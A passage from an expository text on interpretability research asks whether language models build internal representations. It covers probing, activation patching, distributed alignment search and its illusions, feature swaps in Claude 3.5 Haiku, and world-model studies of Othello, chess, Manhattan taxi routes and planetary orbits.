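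Lepori and colleagues reproduced this in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and in OLMo-2-13B. They used grids of 16 and 25 words, and also lines of 16 and 25 words, for which the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours. They trained no probe, so there were no labels from which a probe could have learned the layout. Instead, they averaged the activations for each word over a stretch of the list and calculated two measures. *Dirichlet energy* is the share of the total squared distance between words that lies between neighbours:

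$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{\sum_{i,j} \|h_i - h_j\|^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the averaged vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as neighbours' vectors become more alike. *Distance correlation* compares the distance between two words' vectors with the number of steps between the words on the grid, and rises as the activations match the grid more closely. As the list grew, the energy generally fell and the distance correlation generally rose, although in some models the match later got worse.

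In the first experiment, the models had to give a valid next word. They did so reliably when the list was already part of their own reply and they only had to continue it. They struggled when the list was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the reply. Their activations mirrored the layout at least as well in this second condition, so a poorer map can't explain the difference. Longer lists didn't help either. Continuing the list doesn't require a map, because if "city" has appeared before, repeating the word that followed it is always a valid step.

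The second experiment required more than copying. After the list, the prompt contained examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two steps below it on the grid, and then a new word for the model to pair. Lepori and colleagues tried 1,000 arrangements of words for each setting, usually with ten examples of the rule. The open-weights models did poorly overall. On the 4-by-4 grid, they scored about 40% whether the rule was one step down or two.

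Even 40% is modest. For the one-step rule, choosing at random among the words that appeared next to the new word in the list would score 33%. (On the 16-word line, the same method would score 53%.) This method would never work for the two-step rule, but guessing by elimination would. The six examples in that rule's prompt used 12 of the 16 words, and the new word was a thirteenth, so a random guess among the remaining three would be right a third of the time.

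Lepori and colleagues then checked whether the models had failed to spot the rule. They replaced the list with a description that gave each word's coordinates, and some models scored over 75% on the 4-by-4 grid. So the models could often apply the rule when the prompt spelled out the layout, but not when they had to rely on what they had picked up from the list. The activations for the words were also less grid-like in the examples of the rule than in the list.

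Lepori and colleagues conclude that the learned grid has little effect in the later rule task. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred this from failures and did not test it by altering the grid. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, did alter activations, using lists that mixed two competing layouts. When they transplanted late-layer activations from one run into another, the preference for one layout transferred almost completely. They think models infer the layout and copy recent steps at the same time. Both findings may be right, since a grid could help a model continue the list but be useless to it in the rule task. Harding's criteria allow for this because they apply to one task at a time.

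Lepori and colleagues also gave the rule task to four closed models that reason in writing before answering: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Several did much better than the open-weights models on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. With an explicit description of the grid, both Gemini models were nearly perfect. Telling the models the size of the grid and what kind of rule to look for improved their scores, but not to 100%. All four models date from 2025, and their successors may well do better.

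The researchers had no access to these models' activations, so they could not check whether the models had a hidden grid they could use. Instead, they asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a list, and accepted any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size. The models usually passed. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often made it worse at the rule task, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did better with no written reasoning. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its internal states, and that it may have learned to use them in this narrow setting.

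## What does it show when changing an internal state changes what the model says?

A probe can't show that a network uses the information the probe finds, so researchers test for use with a *causal intervention*, changing an activation during a run and seeing how the output changes. But any large enough change will alter the output. If someone edits what seems to be the record of Ruth's ring and the network starts producing gibberish, the edit has only done damage. By Yetman's better standard, behaviour should change in ways that fit what the state supposedly represents. If researchers change the ring's recorded location from the teapot to a biscuit tin, the network should send Ruth's brother to the tin, and its answers about the cat and the trains should stay the same.

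### Four ways to change an activation

Let $h$ be the activation at some layer and word position while the network processes the teapot story. The crudest intervention is *ablation*, which removes something. Researchers can delete the whole activation, or only the part that lies along one direction $v$, a vector of length one:

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

If the network then can no longer say where the ring is but still answers other questions about the story, its answer depended on something along $v$. To rule out general damage, researchers should also remove random directions and check that the network can still locate the ring. Even then, ablation doesn't show what the direction carried, which may have been the ring's location or the fact that there was a ring. Ablation can also miss a state that the network uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking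 for?*, mention earlier work in which normally inactive components took over when researchers disabled another component.

*Steering* adds something instead:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is often the average activation in stories with the tin minus the average in stories with the teapot, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the network now names the tin, that is some support for the representation account, but the vector might just make the word "tin" more likely in any sentence. Asking what the ring's container is made of would help separate these possibilities, because the answer doesn't include the word. Researchers also need to steer with random vectors of the same length for comparison. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used 20 and picked the best $\alpha$ for each, as they had for the real vector. Comparisons with a single random vector had proved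 unreliable.

*Activation patching* copies an activation from another run:

1. Run the network on the tin story (the source) and store its activation $h_s$.
2. Run it on the teapot story (the base), but replace the activation $h_b$ with $h_s$.
3. Measure how far the answer moves from "teapot" towards "tin".

The usual measure is the network's score for "tin" minus its score for "teapot", and the effect of the patch is the change in that difference. The patch should come at a position after the word "teapot", so that it doesn't just change the word that the network copies. As a control, the same patch from a different story in which the ring is also in the teapot should not change the answer. Patching copies everything at that position, so it can show where the information is but not whether the network keeps the location separate from the other information there.

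*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) copies only part of the activation. If the columns of $P$ are a few perpendicular directions of length one, the patch is

$$h' = h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

The researchers propose an algorithm, such as "store the ring's container, then answer from the store". They keep the network fixed and adjust $P$ until the patched network answers as the algorithm would if its stored value changed. They then test $P$ on new pairs of stories. The share of pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. High accuracy is more specific evidence than a successful whole-state patch, because everything outside the chosen directions still comes from the teapot story. But DAS needs the most controls, because a search for some way to change the answer may find one that the network never uses.

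### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model assigns a 98% probability to "Austin" as the continuation. The text never names Texas. The model may have learned a direct link from Dallas and "capital" to Austin, or it may first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. These are the alternatives in Russell's account of telescoping, where the middle step, here Texas, may or may not have dropped out.

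Single neurons in such models tend to respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model that imitates Haiku using 30 million *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to something recognisable. They traced which features promoted which others on this text, and grouped those with related meanings. In their diagram, Dallas features activate Texas features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features together promote "Austin".

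The replacement model is only an approximation, so the researchers tested the diagram on Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features also became inactive, and the leading answers became the capitals of other states, Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When they inhibited the features that promote capitals, the model stopped naming capitals.

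They then ran the same text with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. When they ran the Dallas text again with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones activated, the model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with four other places.

| City in the other text | Features swapped in for Texas | Multiplier | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
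| Oakland | California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain these answers, since the prompt still contained "Dallas". If the Texas features had been a by-product of the word "Dallas" that played no part in producing the answer, changing them would have left the answer as Austin. The rest of the computation also worked with whichever place the researchers supplied, as we would expect if the model combines "capital" with a separate record of the place.

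The diagram in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also shows a direct connection from the Dallas features to features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut in this example. We can't tell from the swaps how strong the shortcut is, because the researchers pushed the Texas features below zero. This may have actively suppressed "Austin" and outweighed a direct link that would otherwise have been enough to produce it.

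The habit account was supposed to do without internal stand-ins. A habit theorist could describe the Texas features as an unspoken word, one more link in a chain of associations. That may be right about what the features stand for, but an unspoken word is still an internal stand-in.

The study also edited features for a word the model had not yet written. Asked for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". In a related test that pushed the line towards ending in "green", edits at any position other than the line break had no effect.

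Lindsey and colleagues say they chose examples that worked. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in about half of the poems. The experiments show that Haiku can use an unnamed internal state to reach an answer, but not how often it does.

### A patch that creates its own route

DAS can succeed by opening a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that takes in a number $x$, computes three hidden values and outputs $x$ again:

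$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ both varies with the input and affects the output. $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1 and we want the network to behave as if it were 5. Patching $h_3$ from a run on 5 achieves this, but so does patching along the direction $(1/\sqrt2,\, 1/\sqrt2,\, 0)$, an equal mix of $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden values are $(1,0,1)$ for input 1 and $(5,0,5)$ for input 5, so the patching formula adds $(2,2,0)$ to the first and gives $(3,2,1)$. The output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch uses a difference in $h_1$, which never affects the output, to activate $h_2$, which is normally dormant.

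Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, and the model must complete a sentence that begins "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is "Mary", and the model finds it partly by tracking which name came first. The researchers used DAS to look for a single direction that encodes the order of the names, once inside the MLP of a late-middle layer and once in the residual stream after it. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Above 100%, the model preferred the wrong name on average.

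| What the patch copied | Inside the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the relevant later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect came from a part that can't influence the output by itself, and copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests, and they accept that the model uses it.

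Some of DAS's developers disagreed. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, note that the 46.7% patch flipped only 4.2% of the model's predictions, which they count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components with such an effect would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Each direction in that experiment was fitted to a single pair of facts and not tested on others, so it may do nothing more general than produce the other fact's answer. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with Mary and John, which used new names and sentences for testing.

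They argue mainly that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, they remove from the $h_3$ direction the part that can't affect the output, and the patched output drops from 5 to 1.8. But it drops only because the remaining part is shorter than one. If we rescale that part to length one, as the patching formula assumes, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the deceptive direction, so this network is too small for the test to tell good directions from bad ones.

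Wu and colleagues would rather call dormant routes discoveries about a network than illusions, but the label matters little for the question of representation. A state represents the order of the names only if the model normally uses it to complete the sentence, and the whole-activation patch suggests that the model doesn't use the MLP state this way.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use that whole-activation patch as a general control. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of copying all of it. So if copying the whole state moves the answer by 1 and copying the part along one direction moves it by 1.2, copying the rest must move it back by about 0.2. The larger effect doesn't mean the direction isolates the concept more cleanly. DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective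 rewards larger effects.

In one small model, intervening on a learned direction shifted the model's verdict on a film review three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the method and changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, and most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Copying the whole internal state involves no learning, so it shows how much of an effect the model itself produces at that point in the network.

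### Activations that no text would produce

An intervention can also put the network into a state it would never reach by processing text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods do this, including DAS and adding the difference between two classes' average activations.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the B inputs makes the network classify it as A. But this classification depends on a unit that is inactive for every genuine A and every genuine B, so the experiment reveals nothing about how the network normally recognises an A. Other departures from the network's normal internal states are harmless because they don't affect the later layers. Whether a departure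 matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim, and Grant and colleagues say that they have no general method for telling.

Anthropic's study multiplied some features by up to 15, which has been cited as an example of an extreme edit. The Dallas swaps used smaller multipliers, but British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire needed 8, while California and Georgia needed only 2. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that places other than US states may fit less naturally into the route. The results for California and Georgia are therefore better evidence about what the model normally does.

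Still, an accidental route explains a flip between two classes much better than it explains five correct capitals. If the intervention had merely disrupted the model, the model would be unlikely to answer "Victoria" for British Columbia and "Constantinople" for the Byzantine Empire.

Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the same properties. This reduces the risk of hidden routes but doesn't eliminate it. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy.

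### Any network, any algorithm

DAS belongs to a wider approach called *causal abstraction*, in which a network counts as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm's variables can be mapped to the network's states so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding state. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a complicated enough mapping of this kind can match any network to any algorithm.

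Their proof assumes that the network and the algorithm solve the same task, that every layer preserves all the information in the input, and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that would produce it. Roughly, a powerful enough mapping can then recover the input from the activation, work out what the algorithm would answer, and construct an activation that makes the network give that answer. The mapping is then doing the computation attributed to the network, just as an overly powerful probe can.

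The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues took language models with random weights, which can't do the task with Mary and John, and aligned them with an algorithm for it. Interchange intervention accuracy was 100% with a flexible non-linear mapping. Linear mappings came close to that only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability at the task.

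One response is to allow only linear mappings, as standard DAS does. This limits how much the mapping can compute, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. It also doesn't deal with dormant routes, since the deceptive directions that Makelov and colleagues found were linear. They even found a more effective one after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

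A second safeguard is to patch random subspaces too, and count only how much better the learned subspace does. Steele and colleagues did this with texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They used DAS to find a subspace of at most four dimensions that controls which of the two colours the model gives. The random baseline shows how often an arbitrary edit of the same kind works, but it can't show that the model normally relies on the learned subspace.

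New tasks provide a harder test. Steele and colleagues trained a subspace on one kind of context, such as counterfactuals, then tested it on others, including beliefs, fiction and the past. It also controlled the answers in those contexts, well above the random baseline, in three unrelated model families. In another experiment, they gave the model a rule that depended on an object's colour. One subspace controlled the model's conclusion from the rule, and a different one controlled its answer about the colour.

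We would have no reason to expect a mapping that only reproduced the right answers in training to carry over like this. Sutter and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. They describe such a mapping as a form of extreme overfitting. Success on new tasks is therefore a better answer to the theorem than linearity alone.

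## Do models trained on moves, routes and orbits recover the system behind them?

Nobody can write down the complete system behind ordinary English text. Ruth's story depends on kitchens, jewellers, trains and families, so researchers looking for a network's record of the ring have to guess what else the network might be tracking. Board games, street maps and planetary orbits are easier to study because researchers know every possible state of the system and the rules by which it changes. They can calculate the true state for any input and check the network's activations against it. The training data also leaves that state out, since it lists moves without showing the board, or turns without showing the map.

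In these experiments, a *world model* means internal states and transitions that match those of the system that generated the training data. The states of a board game are its positions, and the transitions are the changes that moves make to them. A network can match the states well but the transitions badly, and this difference matters for most of the results below.

### A board that the move lists never show

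In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can therefore change squares on the far side of the board, and the list of moves doesn't include those changes.

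Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the data included no explicit information about which squares were neighbours. On new games, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy.

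To check that the network hadn't memorised its games, they removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which cut a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so it can't have been recalling whole games. It could still have learned short-range patterns from the other three openings, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same board.

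The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong more than 25% of the time on an untrained network, so it could not work out the board that accurately from just any record of the moves.

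To find out whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues edited it. They adjusted the activation $x$ in small steps until the probe $p$ reported a chosen board $B'$ that differed from the real one in a single square:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $L$ measures how far the probe's reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. They began at a middle layer and repeated the edit at every later one, because otherwise information from before the edit would have re-entered. If the new board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal ones, plus the legal ones it had left out. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with the 2.68 it would have averaged if it had ignored the edit.

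Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach, and these averaged only 0.06 errors. Learned associations between past moves and next moves are hard to square with this result, because no sequence of legal moves leads to these boards. The edit would also be unlikely to produce nearly all the legal moves for an impossible board by accident.

### Mine and yours

The failure of the linear probes was puzzling because many other features in transformers can be read with a weighted sum. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong categories. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

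A little algebra shows why this defeated the linear probes. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $p$ be $+1$ if that player is Black and $-1$ if White. The disc's colour, with black as $+1$, is then

$$b = m \times p$$

If the network stores $m$ along some direction, a black disc gives a positive reading on Black's turns and a negative one on White's. A linear probe for "black" can't use a direction that changes sign at every move, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ equals their product. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply them. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda's account of the discovery, speculates that the earlier probes did this. If so, they computed part of the board state themselves instead of reading it all from the network.

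With the new labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% using black and white. Guessing each square's most common state at that stage of the game would have scored 62%. Editing also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream, and averaged 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc. A step-by-step search has many more chances than this simple addition to find an artificial way of changing the model's output.

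The network seems to use shortcuts alongside the board to find legal moves, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Dallas and Austin. From about the middle of the game, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Late in the game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal, so a cruder rule might be enough. But editing the board still changed the late-game predictions as intended, with 0.11 errors on average against 1.99 without an edit.

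### A board built from local rules

Othello-GPT can't update the board after each move, as a person following a game would, because a game may have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers to work out the current position. In 2024, researchers reported that it appears instead to combine many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe one of these rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is right when the new disc has trapped B4 and C4 against D4. It is wrong on some other boards, such as when the new disc captured along a different line, so other rules have to correct it.

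Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions such as whether E2 is empty, to predict how active the neuron would be. In layer 5, trees only four questions deep predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced those 913 neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons altogether.

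Singh and colleagues also tested whether particular neurons did what their trees suggested. A move to H3, for example, may be legal because of discs on a diagonal or because of discs in a row. The researchers switched off the neurons that respond to one such pattern. For the 48 squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 8% of the positions where a different pattern made it legal. The neurons therefore have roughly the predicted effect, but the probability usually didn't fall that far, so other mechanisms must also contribute. Singh and colleagues mention one possibility, circuits that pass changes of ownership from turn to turn without following local rules.

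The board in Othello-GPT is still a representation if local rules produce it, just as a weather map is still a map if every forecaster who contributed to it used rules of thumb. Some researchers have contrasted this "bag of heuristics" with a world model, but the board meets Harding's criteria, since probes can read it, edits to it change the moves, and a rule that misfires can mark a disc as the wrong player's. The rules in the later layers also respond to who owns which squares, which is a fact about the board and not about the list of moves, so they couldn't work without something that tracks ownership.

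These findings give the habit account some support. The network has separate detectors for separate places and directions, as we would expect if training had built up many small associations, and nothing in the findings suggests that it has a single general rule for trapping discs. So Othello-GPT represents the states of the game well but may have only a patchwork of detectors for the transitions between them.

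A patchwork should leave gaps, and Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found some in *From States to Dynamics*. The total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. This is consistent with the error rate of 0.01%, which counts only the single most probable move. Cao and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate legal from illegal moves and to tell which rule an illegal move had broken. They have not yet tested whether the network uses that information.

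### Agreement between networks

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello experiment with seven kinds of language model, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters. When trained on all the random games, each chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to between 3% and 6% when they had to produce two moves in a row. For models trained on about 130,000 championship games, it was between 22% and 37%. Earlier training on ordinary language usually made the models worse at Othello.

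Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with each other to avoid the weaknesses of probes. They looked for a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's and found similarities of 69% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided.

This evidence is weaker in one important way, because networks trained on the same games might match each other by picking up the same shortcuts rather than by representing the board. The models in this comparison had each trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games chose an illegal next move 27% to 38% of the time. The closest match was between two models that were each wrong about a third of the time, so they did not share an accurate grasp of Othello. Yuan and Søgaard do report a more direct sign of the layout in two of their best models. In these, the square whose vector was most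 similar to that of the predicted move was next to it on the board.

### Forcing a chess model to break the rules

Test games can make a network look better than it is, because they resemble the games it trained on. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) therefore looked for games that would make chess models fail. They asked whether a model is *sound*, meaning that its next move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so a single illegal move proves it unsound.

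They trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves, using six collections of games and four training methods. The adversary plays White and makes only legal moves, while the model plays Black. Before each turn, the strongest version of the adversary goes through its own legal moves and looks at how the model would respond to each. It then picks the one after which some illegal reply has the highest probability:

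$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \,\text{legal}}\;\; \max_{r \,\text{illegal after}\, a} M(r \mid \text{game so far}, a)$$

Here $M$ is the probability that the model gives to a reply $r$. Each model played 1,000 games against this opponent, each starting from ten moves taken from that model's training data. The table gives the share of games in which models trained on ordinary next-token prediction made an illegal move. Two columns give the results against an opponent that played random legal moves. "Sampled" means that the model drew each token from its four most likely tokens instead of always taking the top one.

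| Training games | Number | Random opponent, top choice | Random opponent, sampled | Adversary, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 500,000 | 95.4% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| Random legal moves | 2 million | 85.4% | 88.6% | 99.5% |
| Random legal moves | 10 million | 67.3% | 70.3% | 95.8% |
| High-quality games | 500,000 | 82.3% | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| Games by the chess engine Stockfish | 8 million | 14.9% | 32.6% | 78.7% |
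| Human games from the website Lichess | 16 million | 10.7% | 24.6% | 65.4% |

When the models always played their top-ranked move, the adversary still beat those trained on random games at least 97% of the time and the Lichess model in just under 40% of games. Yet on ordinary test games, models trained on the three largest collections played legally at least 99.75% of the time.

Some of the gap arises because small error rates per move add up over a game. A model whose moves are legal 99.9% of the time will still make an illegal move in about 7% of games in which it makes 70 moves, since $0.999^{70} \approx 0.93$. This effect is far too small to explain the results against the adversary.

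The Lichess model looks the most reliable, but Balogh and Jelasity suspected it mainly kept to familiar kinds of game. They started games with random legal moves that weren't in the training data. After 20 such moves the adversary won 67% of games, and after 60 it won 86%. A system that had learned how pieces move shouldn't be affected by how the position arose.

Balogh and Jelasity also found that many models, especially those they had trained to predict all the legal moves at once, failed suddenly when a game went past the 150-move limit of the training games. They take this as a sign that the models have no abstract record of the board, but a model with an accurate record could also fail there, because transformers of this type learn a separate vector for each position in the text, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the end of the longest game.

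### Was the chess board inert?

Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the chess board from their models, and concluded that in most models the decoded board had no causal role in choosing the next move. One reason is that an adversary that tried to make the probe's reading as wrong as possible was often no better at causing illegal moves than an opponent playing at random. Another is that even when the adversary succeeded, most of the large-data models' illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board, so the probe had read enough of the position correctly to rule them out.

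They also calculated which change in the activations would most improve the probe's reading and which would most improve the model's choice of move. The two changes were in almost perpendicular directions in every model. Training a model to report the board in addition to predicting moves barely changed how often it broke the rules.

This may not contradict the Othello results, because the methods differed. Li, Nanda and their colleagues edited the model's internal board and saw its moves change, while Balogh and Jelasity's evidence comes from attacks and from comparing directions. Their probes also read the last layer, where a network may have little left to do except score the next token. The model may no longer be using the board by then, just as Llama-2 apparently no longer used release dates in its late layers. These models' activations have 768 dimensions, and two unrelated directions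 in a space that large will be nearly perpendicular anyway. The measurements are good evidence that the model doesn't use the board in its last layer, but it could still use one in an earlier layer.

*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) cites work on other chess models in which researchers did edit the decoded pieces, and the move probabilities shifted as expected. Editing earlier layers of Balogh and Jelasity's models would help settle the matter. The illegal moves would remain a problem either way, because a model can track the board and still lack reliable rules for using it.

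### Manhattan with flyovers

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the same mismatch between good predictions and a poor model of the system. They turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions, such as "east, north", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. The transformers predicted a valid turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections, and probes could apparently read the taxi's current location from their activations.

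A simplified version of Connect Four shows why such scores can mislead. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. A difference between two boards may not affect which moves are legal until hundreds of moves later.

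Vafa and colleagues therefore look at longer continuations, using two tests they call *compression* and *distinction*. In the compression test, two taxi rides take different routes to the same intersection. Any list of directions that is possible after one ride is also possible after the other, so a model that has the map should treat the two rides alike. In the distinction test, the rides end at different intersections. Some list of directions will work from one intersection but not from the other, and the model should detect this.

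The taxi models did badly on these tests. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from a model's directions had streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Detours also ruined the models' ability to find routes. A driver who has memorized many routes but has no map may have the same trouble after a single wrong turn.

A language model gives every continuation some probability, so the tests depend on how small a probability researchers treat as ruling a continuation out. Balogh and Jelasity designed their adversary partly to avoid relying on this threshold. But the failures on detours don't depend on the threshold, and they are the more practical reason to doubt the map.

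Training data made a large difference in Othello. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of the results, the network trained on championship games treated the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it, while the network trained on random games did not. The championship network also produced mostly invalid games after the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. Expert players visit only a small part of the game and avoid bad moves as consistently as illegal ones, so their games give a network little chance to learn which moves are illegal and which are only bad.

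### Accurate orbits from the wrong law

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be by fitting ellipses to their paths. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applied to problems Kepler's geometry couldn't solve. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned only the shapes of the paths, as Kepler did, or also the law that explains them, as Newton did.

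They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then applied what they call an *inductive bias probe*, which tests what a network assumes when it has to learn something new from a few examples. This is not a probe in the usual sense of a classifier trained on activations.

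The method is easiest to follow in one of their smaller examples, in which an agent moves along a line of five positions. Starting from position 1, the moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both lead to position 2. The test has four steps:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network further on a few sequences of moves, each paired with the label of the position where it ends.
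3. Record which labels the network predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat with many new sets of random labels.

If the network has learned to think of sequences in terms of where they end, it should give both sequences above the same label every time, whatever the labels are. Let $\phi(x)$ be the true position after sequence $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the network's prediction after further training on dataset $D$. Two scores measure how well the network respects the true positions and how well it distinguishes them:

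$$\text{Respect} = \Pr\left[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\right]$$

$$\text{Distinguish} = 1 - \Pr\left[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\right]$$

A network that always predicted 0 would score perfectly for respect and fail at distinguishing. Vafa and colleagues report both on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On the line of five positions, the transformer's top choice of move was always legal, but it scored 0.48 for respect and 0.68 for distinguishing. An LSTM, an older design that carries a running state from one token to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

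For orbits, the true state consists of the planets' masses and their positions and velocities relative to the sun. When the researchers replaced the random labels with simple functions of that state, the network again generalised badly. It made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

They also trained it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

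$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. After training on 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, the network's remaining predictions were poor. In a larger experiment, the researchers used software to search for a formula that would fit the forces it predicted. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, none of them close to Newton's. In one sample the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. When they gave another model the true state directly, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

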